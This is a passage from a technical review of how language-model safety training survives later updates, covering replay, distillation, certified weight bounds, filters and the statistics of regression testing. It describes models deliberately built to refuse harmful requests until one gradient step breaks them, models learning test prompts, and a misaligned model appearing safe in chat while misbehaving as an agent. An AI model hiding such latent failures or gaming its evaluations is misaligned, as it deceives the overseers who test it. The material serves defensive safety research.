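| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

The three methods that use stored safety examples did best. EWC did badly on both measures, perhaps because weights that matter for refusals also matter for coding, and penalizing changes to each weight separately can't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones.

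Only a small number of safety examples need to be stored. The maths experiments used 250, or 5% of the task data. Alssum and colleagues also tried 50, in a harder test where a tenth of the training data paired harmful requests with harmful answers. With DER, the attack success rate was 3.5% using 50 examples and 2.3% using 250.

The methods differ more clearly in that harder test. A-GEM's rate after maths rose to 16.6%. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the data, LwF's rate was 55.6% and DER's was 3.5%. LwF's rates with a tenth of the data harmful are identical to its rates on clean data for all three tasks, so one of the published tables may contain an error. The clean results are more relevant to defence conflicts, because a provider's own safety fix shouldn't teach harmful answers, but they come from a single later update.

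DER also seems to have a drawback. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, the DER models refused 9% to 16% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. But this comparison leaves out the safety-trained model from before the fine-tuning. That model may have refused just as many, in which case DER preserved an existing fault along with the protection.

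### Teaching refusals again or copying the old model

A later study supports that reading. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated two things that replay can do. Exposure trains the model on supplied answers, such as written refusals. Distillation trains it to match the old model's scores on the same examples, as in DER. Their loss function is

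loss = task loss + β × exposure loss + α × distillation loss

They set α and β to 0 or 1, which gives four kinds of training: exposure only, distillation only, both and neither. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in sequence: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The replay set had 500, with 350 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 150 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers.

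The table gives the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The harmless prompts come from a test set of requests that models often mistake for harmful ones.

| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless prompts refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 52% | 13% | 6% | 72% |
| No replay | 70% | 4% | 38% | 11% |
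| Exposure | 1% | 66% | 1% | 77% |
| Distillation | 47% | 18% | 5% | 75% |
| Both | 7% | 61% | 1% | 72% |

Distillation kept both models close to their starting behaviour. Llama still gave few harmful answers but refused a great many requests unnecessarily, while Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests. Distillation therefore comes closer to the goal of an RRR near zero, but it can only preserve a protection that already exists. This limit also explains why DER looked much stronger in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues, who had just given their models 10,000 safety examples.

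Exposure is better understood as additional safety training, because it left both models giving fewer harmful answers than before the updates. However, Mistral then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts. On an easier set of harmless prompts, Llama's refusals rose from 5% to 25% with exposure and to 10% with both signals, but did not change with distillation.

The mix of examples in the replay set also affects this trade-off. In two of the task orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado retrained Mistral with both signals and equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in the replay set. Its refusal rate on difficult harmless prompts fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, and its rate of harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points. A provider could probably find a better balance than the main experiment did, but would have to measure refusals, because scores on the new tasks were nearly the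 same in all four kinds of training.

Replay made the order of the updates matter much less. Without it, Llama's rate of harmful answers right after the science-question update was 10% when that update came first and averaged 48% when it came last. With both signals, the final rate was between 0.8% and 2.1% in all six possible orders. The pattern also held for Gemma 2 9B, whose average rate rose from 2.1% to 8.5% without replay and stayed at 2.1% with both signals.

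These results complicate the case for preserving a model's internal activity, as CTDR does. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far training had rotated the direction in Mistral's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.98 with distillation and only 0.72 with exposure, yet the model trained with exposure gave far fewer harmful answers. A provider can evidently keep a model safe while its internal activity changes considerably, so internal measurements can't replace tests of its answers.

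All of these figures come from harmful requests made without a jailbreak. This is a serious gap, because the regression in GPT-3.5 was clear under automated attacks but barely visible with plain questions. Replay could preserve refusals of plain requests while resistance to jailbreaks declines. A provider could add known jailbreaks to the replay set, but the model might then learn to recognise those particular prompts.

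It is also unclear how well replay works when the later update is another defence. With Arif and colleagues' small prefix patches, replay helped with bias but not with toxicity.

### Leaving out disruptive training examples

Replay requires the provider to keep suitable safety examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, instead remove some of the new training data. They look at the size of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly that example would change the weights. For each batch of data, they:

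1. calculate the model's loss on every example and discard those more than one standard deviation from the average
2. calculate the gradient for each remaining example
3. train on the examples whose gradients are closest in size to the median, keeping a number equal to a fifth of the original batch.

They fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on four tasks in a row: general instruction following, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the training stages and three repetitions.

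| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-based selection | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

O-LoRA keeps the weight changes for each new task at right angles to those for earlier tasks. Training on less data can protect a model by itself, so random selection is the most useful comparison. Choosing examples by gradient did clearly better than random selection, but it took 51% more computing because it calculates gradients for examples it then discards. Average task scores were about 2 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5, 4 points higher on Qwen3 and unchanged on Llama.

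Results differ widely between stages, which the averages don't show. Llama's average of 18.3% has a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which Bach and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the four tasks. Someone who tries an old attack after every update would benefit from the worst stage, however good the average is.

The examples with large gradients often had very short answers, such as a category label or a single option. The original model tends to write at length, so training it to answer in one word requires a large change. This might also explain why the science questions did so much damage when they came last in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, although neither study tested this.

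The method leaves out examples with large gradients, which may make it a poor choice for safety fixes. An example has a large gradient when the model's current behaviour is far from the training target, and those are often the cases a fix is meant to correct. If a provider wants a model to forget someone's address, the passages the model has memorised best could produce the largest gradients, so the method would leave them out. Bach and colleagues tested only ordinary tasks, so it is unknown whether a defence would still work after such filtering.

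The continual-learning studies tested more than plain requests. Their hardest attack test was HarmBench, which includes jailbreaks found by automated search. On it, Llama 3.1's attack success rate was 5.0% with gradient-based selection, 10.0% with O-LoRA and 27.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The test would represent an adaptive attacker only if the search ran separately against each protected model.

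### Certified updates

Unlike these methods, the one in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) guarantees, under certain assumptions, that a protection survives. The provider chooses a property that the current model has, such as an error rate below 10% on an earlier task. The provider then searches for a region around the current weights in which every setting of the weights has that property. After any later training, the provider moves the resulting weights to the nearest point inside the region. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the update uses.

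In practice, the region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. If a weight must stay between 0.45 and 0.58 and new training sets it to 0.70, the provider changes it to 0.58.

To prove that the whole box is safe, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate the range of outputs it allows. If a unit multiplies an input of 2 by the weight just described, its output lies between 0.90 and 1.16. If the next layer multiplies that output by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the result lies between 0.81 and 1.28. The calculation continues to the end of the network, and the box is safe if the worst possible outputs satisfy the property. This takes at most four times as much computing as running the network normally.

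The ranges widen at every layer because the calculation allows for every weight having its worst value at once. In a deep network, the only box that can be certified may be so narrow that the early layers can hardly change. The guarantee would still hold but leave little room for a new fix. Preserving several protections makes a fix harder to find, because the updated weights must lie inside the boxes for all of them.

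The guarantee also concerns an average over a particular kind of input, which the provider estimates from a sample. For a risk score between 0 and 1, a target δ and N independent test examples, the worst average in the box must satisfy

worst average on the sample ≤ δ − √( ln(1/p) / (2N) )

where p is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 404 prompts and p at 5%, the square root is about 0.06. To certify a rate of harmful answers below 10%, the provider would need a worst case below about 4% on the sample.

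The guarantee rules out only one kind of regression, a worse average on familiar prompts. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random from the provider's test distribution, so a new jailbreak could work every time on a model that satisfies the guarantee on ordinary harmful requests.

The experiments used models very different from a commercial language model. One trained a network with two small convolutional layers on five pairs of handwritten digits in turn. Another used ResNet18, a standard image model, but trained only its final layer after the first task. The language experiments updated classifiers for hate speech and review sentiment, using text representations from existing language models. The digit experiment does test more updates in a row than the replay studies.

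To extend the method to a chat model, a provider would also need a property that the range calculation can bound. A judge's opinion of a long answer would be very difficult to bound. The provider might instead certify the probability that an answer opens with a refusal, but if safety training is as shallow as Qi and colleagues suggest, an attacker who got past the opening could still obtain a harmful answer.

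### Steering masks

A provider can avoid retraining by changing how the model runs. For example, te Lintelo and colleagues' MASCing uses a mask to steer a mixture-of-experts model between its sub-networks. The provider can add or remove such a mask without overwriting earlier training.

Of the remedies here, only the mask was tested against an attacker that adapted to the model's answers and knew the type of defence. The masked models withstood far more of the attacks, but the test used one mask and no later update, so it doesn't show that the mask would still work after the model changed.

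A mask that steers the model towards refusals today might have less effect after an update, even if the mask itself is unchanged, because it depends on what each sub-network does and further training can change that. The provider would probably have to fit a new mask after each update, which may still take much less work than repeating the safety training.

The later fix could also be a mask, which would leave the refusal training in the weights untouched. But keeping weights fixed doesn't guarantee that behaviour stays the same, as Arif and colleagues found with their frozen toxicity patch. Separate masks for privacy and safety could interfere with each other in a similar way.

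### External filters as a backstop

An external filter is the simplest backstop because an update to the model's weights leaves it in place, but its benefit is limited. On the larger Qwen model, the debiasing update cut the number of prompts needed per harmful answer from about 170 to between three and four. A filter that blocks nine in ten harmful answers would raise those numbers to about 1,700 and 35, so the update would still reduce the number of prompts needed by a factor of about fifty.

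This calculation assumes that the filter blocks the same share of harmful answers before and after the update. If the updated model phrases harmful answers differently, the filter may recognise fewer of them. An attacker can also look for prompts that get past both the model and the filter.

Filters suit some risks better than others. A filter can usually recognise harmful instructions from the answer alone. A stereotyped preference may only become visible over many answers, so a filter that checks them one at a time would miss it. A filter that blocks a person's address needs some record of the address, so the provider keeps data that the person asked it to remove. Storing the address in scrambled form reduces this problem, but the filter may then catch only exact matches.

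Providers also revise their safeguards, as OpenAI did after AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5. Many filters are trained models, so retraining one on new attacks could make it worse at recognising older ones. The provider can guard against this by running the old filter beside the new one and blocking an answer if either flags it. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers, the pair would block between 1% and 2% of them, depending on how often both make the same mistakes.

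## What can testing show before and after an update?

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test that only sends prompts and reads answers can guarantee that a safety fix will survive the next update. Two models can give identical answers to every possible prompt and still react to the same update in completely different ways. A provider can test the model again after the update, but the result depends on which prompts it uses, how many, and who judges the answers.

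### Alignment before and after an update

Bakman and colleagues start with a set O of undesirable pairs, each of a prompt and an answer the model should not give to it. A model is statically aligned if it never gives any of these answers.

Their second definition concerns what happens after an update. Let V be a set of training examples. A gradient step on V changes the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the model's error on those examples:

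new weights = old weights − α × gradient of the loss on V

A model is robustly aligned for V if it is still statically aligned after one such step, whatever the step size α.

Both definitions are very strict. A model fails the first if it gives a single forbidden answer, and most commercial models would probably fail it, given how often testers find jailbreaks. But this doesn't weaken the main result that a model may meet the first definition and still fail the second.

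### Identical answers, different gradients

A model that multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second illustrates the idea behind the proof. In model A both weights are 1, while in model B they are 0.1 and 10. Both models return every input unchanged, so no one can tell them apart by querying them.

Now train both on one example, in which the input 1 should give 0.9. Both models return 1, so both have an error of 0.1. With the usual squared loss, the gradient step lowers each weight by the step size times the error times the other weight. With a step size of 0.1, the results are:

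| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 10 |
| Output for the input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after the step | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0 and 9.999 |
| Output for the input 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

Model A moves slightly towards the target. Model B's first weight changes a lot because its second weight is large, and the model now returns 0 for every input.

Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They write the last layer of a network as a product W₂W₁, then insert an invertible matrix A and its inverse:

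(W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁) = W₂W₁

The outputs stay the same, but the gradients change. For almost any V and any forbidden pair, A can be chosen so that one step on V makes the network give the forbidden answer. If the original network was robust, there are now two networks that give identical answers but only one is robust, so even unlimited queries can't certify robustness. A second theorem extends this to many forbidden answers at once, and the number that can be hidden grows in proportion to the size of the network's hidden layer.

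The proof covers a simplified case in which the network outputs a single number and the update changes only the last two layers. The matrix A must also match the update data and step size, so anyone building such a model would have to know or guess the next update.

The theorem also limits attackers. With only black-box access, they can't reliably tell from a model's current answers which protection the next update will weaken, so they have to wait for the update and try again.

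### Models built to fail after an update

To see whether this can happen in language models, Bakman and colleagues made fragile versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model with a two-part loss that favoured good behaviour with its current weights and bad behaviour with the weights it would have after one gradient step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples.

They did this separately for three kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering trivia questions honestly, and withholding facts about fictional authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The table shows each model before and after a single step on the 32 harmless examples.

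| Measure | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful instructions | 97.5% to 97.3% | 95.4% to 8.5% | 94.8% to 4.4% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8% to 58.2% | 54.9% to 6.2% | 61.4% to 12.6% |
| Leakage of forgotten facts (0 to 1) | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Before the step, the fragile Mistral answered more of these harmful instructions safely than the ordinary Mistral, which scored 85.2%. A customer choosing between the two by this test would have picked the fragile one.

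Examples other than those used to build the models could also trigger the unsafe behaviour. A step on other examples from the same dataset cut safe answers to 9.4% for the fragile Llama and 23.2% for the fragile Mistral, and a different instruction dataset had a similar effect. A step on mathematics problems did much less, leaving safe answers at 92.3% and 85.3%. Bakman and colleagues could not build a model that behaved well before the update and badly after it when they used steps a tenth as large.

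Real updates take many steps, but further harmless training repaired only a little of the damage to the fragile Llama. Its rate of safe answers was 8.5% after one step, 2.7% after ten and 18.5% after 200. With other examples from the same dataset, the rate after 200 steps was 31.7%, still far below the original 95.4%.

These results show that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Bakman and colleagues built the fragile models on purpose and leave open whether ordinary training ever produces one. Ordinary models barely changed in the same tests, but the tests used only one training step on 32 examples, a much smaller update than a real safety fix.

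The theorem also doesn't rule out testing the model after the update. Bakman and colleagues discovered the failures by sending ordinary harmful prompts to the updated models, and a provider can do the same before release. A provider has the weights, so it can also apply a trial update to a copy of the current model and test that copy. The trial would have to resemble the real update, since one that used mathematics problems would not have revealed the Llama model's fragility. Certified updates avoid the theorem's limit differently, because their guarantee comes from the weights and not from a sample of answers.

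### What to rerun after an update

The obvious tests to rerun are the attacks and failures that the provider has already fixed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of test cases that combines past failures with tests of facts, policy, privacy and bias. The company reruns the whole set whenever the model version or the prompt template changes. It checks for weaker refusals, more leaked data or more bias, and doesn't require identical wording, which would rarely occur.

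A test set made from past failures can make an update look more effective than it was. Suppose a jailbreak works 10% of the time and enters the set after working once. On the next test, it has a 90% chance of failing and appearing to be fixed, even if the model hasn't changed. The provider should therefore try each attack many times on both the old model and the new one.

The test set also needs variants that nobody used in training. Some prompts that GPT-3.5 had learned to block worked again when reworded, so a test with only the original wording would have exaggerated the protection. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of most questions. Its statistics treat the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit, because a model that fails one paraphrase is likely to fail the others.

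Testers have to cover every risk and report each one separately. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and looked for changes in unrelated behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall score for seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although the score for turning down resources or influence the model didn't need fell by about 18 points. With new questions, it fell by 12 points. A provider that averages safety, privacy and bias into one score after a privacy fix could likewise miss a drop in one of them.

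Test results depend on the model's settings almost as much as on the prompts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, generated jailbreaks against seven open models in their default state, then sent the same jailbreaks after adding a system prompt that gave the model a personality. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of five personalities raised the attack success rate. The largest increase, on Llama 2 7B, was from 2% to 58%. In another combination, one personality lowered the rate from 54% to 2%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded in any setting, so a test using only those requests would have missed these differences. A provider should test the old and new weights with the same varied set of system prompts. Otherwise it could mistake the effect of a new system prompt for the effect of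 training, or miss a regression that appears only in some customers' products.

Kaplan found a similar problem in models that can reason before they answer. After training in which 75% of the medical advice was harmful, Qwen3.5 9B showed no detectable change in self-interest as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the same weights' rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. Many products let users or developers turn reasoning down, so testing only the default setting could miss a regression. Kaplan caused the change with deliberately harmful data, so this doesn't show that safety updates have the same effect.

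A provider deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint only has to test that checkpoint, but to find out whether unlearning tends to weaken refusals, it has to repeat the unlearning with different random seeds. Kaplan did so for some of his fine-tuned models and got very similar falls in self-interest answers, 12.1 and 12.4 points. Meng and colleagues did not repeat theirs, and they say their counts don't estimate how often the same sequence would produce a conflict. A provider that trains several candidates and releases the one with the best score should test that one again on new prompts, because part of its lead is probably luck.

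### Tests as a condition of release

A release gate uses such tests to block any change that makes a chosen score worse. The gate in *Enmo Safety* (2026) checked changes to a model's system prompt. It rejected two because they would have raised the rate of unsafe answers from about 1% to 2.2% and 3.3%. With about 90 test items, those increases amount to one or two more unsafe answers, which could easily be chance. Such a strict rule makes sense for a sentence in a system prompt, which is easy to replace. A provider that has spent weeks on a new model would be more reluctant to discard it over one more unsafe answer.

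The gate also rejected a change by mistake. A platform error had lost one test item, so the gate compared one unsafe answer in 90 with one in 89 and counted the difference as a rise. The developers then changed the gate to compare only items scored in both versions.

The benefit of rerunning fixed tests is clearer for simpler models. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that reruns the same test set on successive versions of text classifiers. In 81 comparisons, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some came from routine changes such as retraining, and the classifiers' usual accuracy scores did not reveal them.

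### How large a change has to be

Any test uses a limited number of prompts, so the measured rate would differ somewhat with another set. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. If p₁ and p₂ are the attack success rates before and after the update, and each comes from a separate sample of n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

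A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. Take two of the results from ConflictEval, which used 404 prompts:

| Update | Attack success rate | Rise | Standard error | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO after DPO, Llama 3.2 1B | 46.7% to 51.0% | 4.3 points | 3.5 points | 1.2 |
| Task-vector editing after CAT, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% to 28.7% | 28.1 points | 2.3 points | 12 |

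Chance can't plausibly explain the result for Qwen. For Llama, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 23% of the time if the update had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 11. The Llama result is therefore equally poor evidence of a regression and of a safe update.

The Llama rise is between 1.2 and 2.1 standard errors. The upper figure assumes that all 1,212 answers, three to each prompt, are independent, which is wrong because a prompt that works once is more likely to work again. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, reports that standard errors can be more than three times as large when they allow for repeated sampling as when they ignore it.

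Before running a test, a provider can calculate the smallest change the test is likely to detect. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors, the change that a test would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. With 404 prompts and rates near 50%, this is about 10 points. Detecting the 4.3-point rise on Llama 80% of the time would take about 2,200 prompts. A test using Kaplan's own set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, so a finding of "no change" would be weak evidence that behaviour had stayed the same.

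Small samples are more useful when a protection is strong. If a model starts with an attack success rate of 0.6%, 404 prompts are enough to detect a rise to a little over 3%. But even if none of the 404 prompts draws a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

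### Comparing the same prompts

The calculation above assumes unrelated sets of prompts, but Meng and colleagues used the same 404 prompts before and after the update. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, because this cancels out the effect of some questions being hard for both.

Score each prompt +1 if its answer became harmful, −1 if it became safe and 0 if the result didn't change. Call the score for prompt i dᵢ and the average over all prompts d̄. In the formula that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the standard error of the average change is

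paired SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

A rise from 46.7% to 51.0% means about 17 more harmful answers out of 404. How convincing this is depends on how many prompts changed in each direction. These examples are invented, with one answer per prompt:

| Became harmful | Became safe | Net rise | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 93 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 43 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 8 | 17 | 3.0 |

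The first row is roughly what we would expect if the answers before and after the update were unrelated, so it gives the same 1.2 as earlier. In the last row, most prompts gave the same result both times and the changes were mostly in one direction, so the same overall rise is good evidence of a real regression. Two checkpoints of one model will often fail on the same prompts, so pairing should usually help. The published tables for ConflictEval give only overall rates, so readers can't tell which row is closest to the real Llama result.

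A black-box user who has saved old answers can use the same method, which may take far fewer prompts to detect a change than comparing two separate samples.

Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the tester runs an unchanged model twice and checks that the difference between the results is close to zero. In 40 such comparisons on his self-interest questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. Readings of one unmodified model also varied by up to 3 points between servers, so it is better to run both versions on the same server.

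Testing for many risks at once produces false alarms, as frequent testing does. If a provider runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The provider should therefore repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new prompts, before discarding the update.

### Errors by automated judges

People can't read every answer in tests of this size, so another model usually decides which ones are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares such judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the answers that people considered harmful (a recall of 0.97), but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless (a precision of 0.84). Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

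Kaplan argues that a judge's errors matter less when the aim is to detect a change, because the same errors occur before and after the update. This is right as long as the error rates stay constant. The rate that the judge reports is

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If the judge's recall is 0.65 and it flags 5% of harmless answers, a true rise of 10 points appears as a rise of 6. The measured change is too small but in the right direction. The RRR isn't affected, because it divides one change by another and the judge's errors shrink both by the same factor.

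An update can also change how a model phrases its answers, which may change the judge's error rates. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 40% before and after an update, but the updated model adds more warnings, and the judge's recall falls from 0.65 to 0.50. The measured rate drops from 29% to 23%, and the update looks like a safety improvement. This risk is realistic because, in the tests of jailbreak judges, adding harmless framing to a harmful answer reversed the chat models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, and the specialised classifier's at most 6.7% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the beginning accounted for much of the effect on the chat models. Safety training mostly changes the beginning of an answer, so chat-model judges may be especially unreliable for comparing a model before and after it.

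*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that judges' errors cancel out. Four specialised judges rated answers that several attacks drew from four open models. Their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing and varied with the attack and the model. For plain harmful requests, one judge was right about 45% of the time on one model and 58% on another. Two checkpoints of the same model are presumably more alike than two different models, so judges' errors should vary less between checkpoints in a regression test.

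These figures also make judges look less accurate than they would be in an ordinary test. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the many plain refusals any judge would recognise. On harmful requests without jailbreaks, Kaplan's judge agreed with the review by Kaplan and an AI assistant on 71 of 72 replies. But people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, so judges can greatly overstate an attack's success.

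Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and an attacker makes 100 tries, the judge has a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer even if all 100 are harmless. A realistic test should allow many tries, so it needs a check on the answers it counts as successes.

Using several judges doesn't rule out errors, because the judges can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes prompts on which nearly all the judges agreed and were consistently wrong. Bakman and colleagues checked their safety results with a second judge, which also found severe failures after the update. The two judges may share some errors, so this check isn't fully independent, but small differences between judges can't explain a fall in safe answers from 95% to 9%.

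A provider can reduce these errors by having people read some of the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Pairing reduces how much they need to read. In the last invented example above, the verdict changed for only 33 of the 404 prompts, and a person could read all 66 answers in an afternoon. They should also read a sample of answers to prompts where the verdict didn't change, in case the judge missed harmful answers that appeared only after the update.

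### Models that have trained on the test

A fixed test becomes less informative once its prompts, or close copies of them, enter the training data. The model can learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer in general. Bakman and colleagues point out that someone building a fragile model could add every question from a known test to the training data, so that the model passes the test but still fails after an update.

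Safety tests can accidentally overlap with the training data. A provider that fixes each reported jailbreak will naturally train on it and, if it uses replay, may include it in every later update. Rerunning the prompt is then a useful check that the fix still works, but it gives little evidence about similar attacks. In ConflictEval, both debiasing methods used training data based on StereoSet, the collection of sentence pairs that also supplied the bias test. Some of the near-zero bias scores may therefore reflect familiarity with this kind of sentence, and some of the later regressions may reflect a loss of that familiarity.

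A provider can keep two sets of test prompts. Engineers can see and train on the first, while a separate team keeps the second secret and regularly writes new variants. The team also has to run each new variant on the old model, since a harder set of prompts would otherwise look like a regression. If the updated model does much better on the first set than on new prompts of similar difficulty, it has probably learned to handle those specific prompts rather than to behave more safely in general.

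Rewording test questions doesn't show how a model behaves in new kinds of situation. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look safe in chat tests, though it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, too. Kaplan's most test-like questions showed at least as much change as the others, but he couldn't rule out that such recognition had an effect.

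A fixed set of prompts also can't represent an attacker who adapts to the new model, as the automated attacks on GPT-3.5 did. To cover such attacks, the provider has to rerun them from the start on both versions, with the same number of queries for each.
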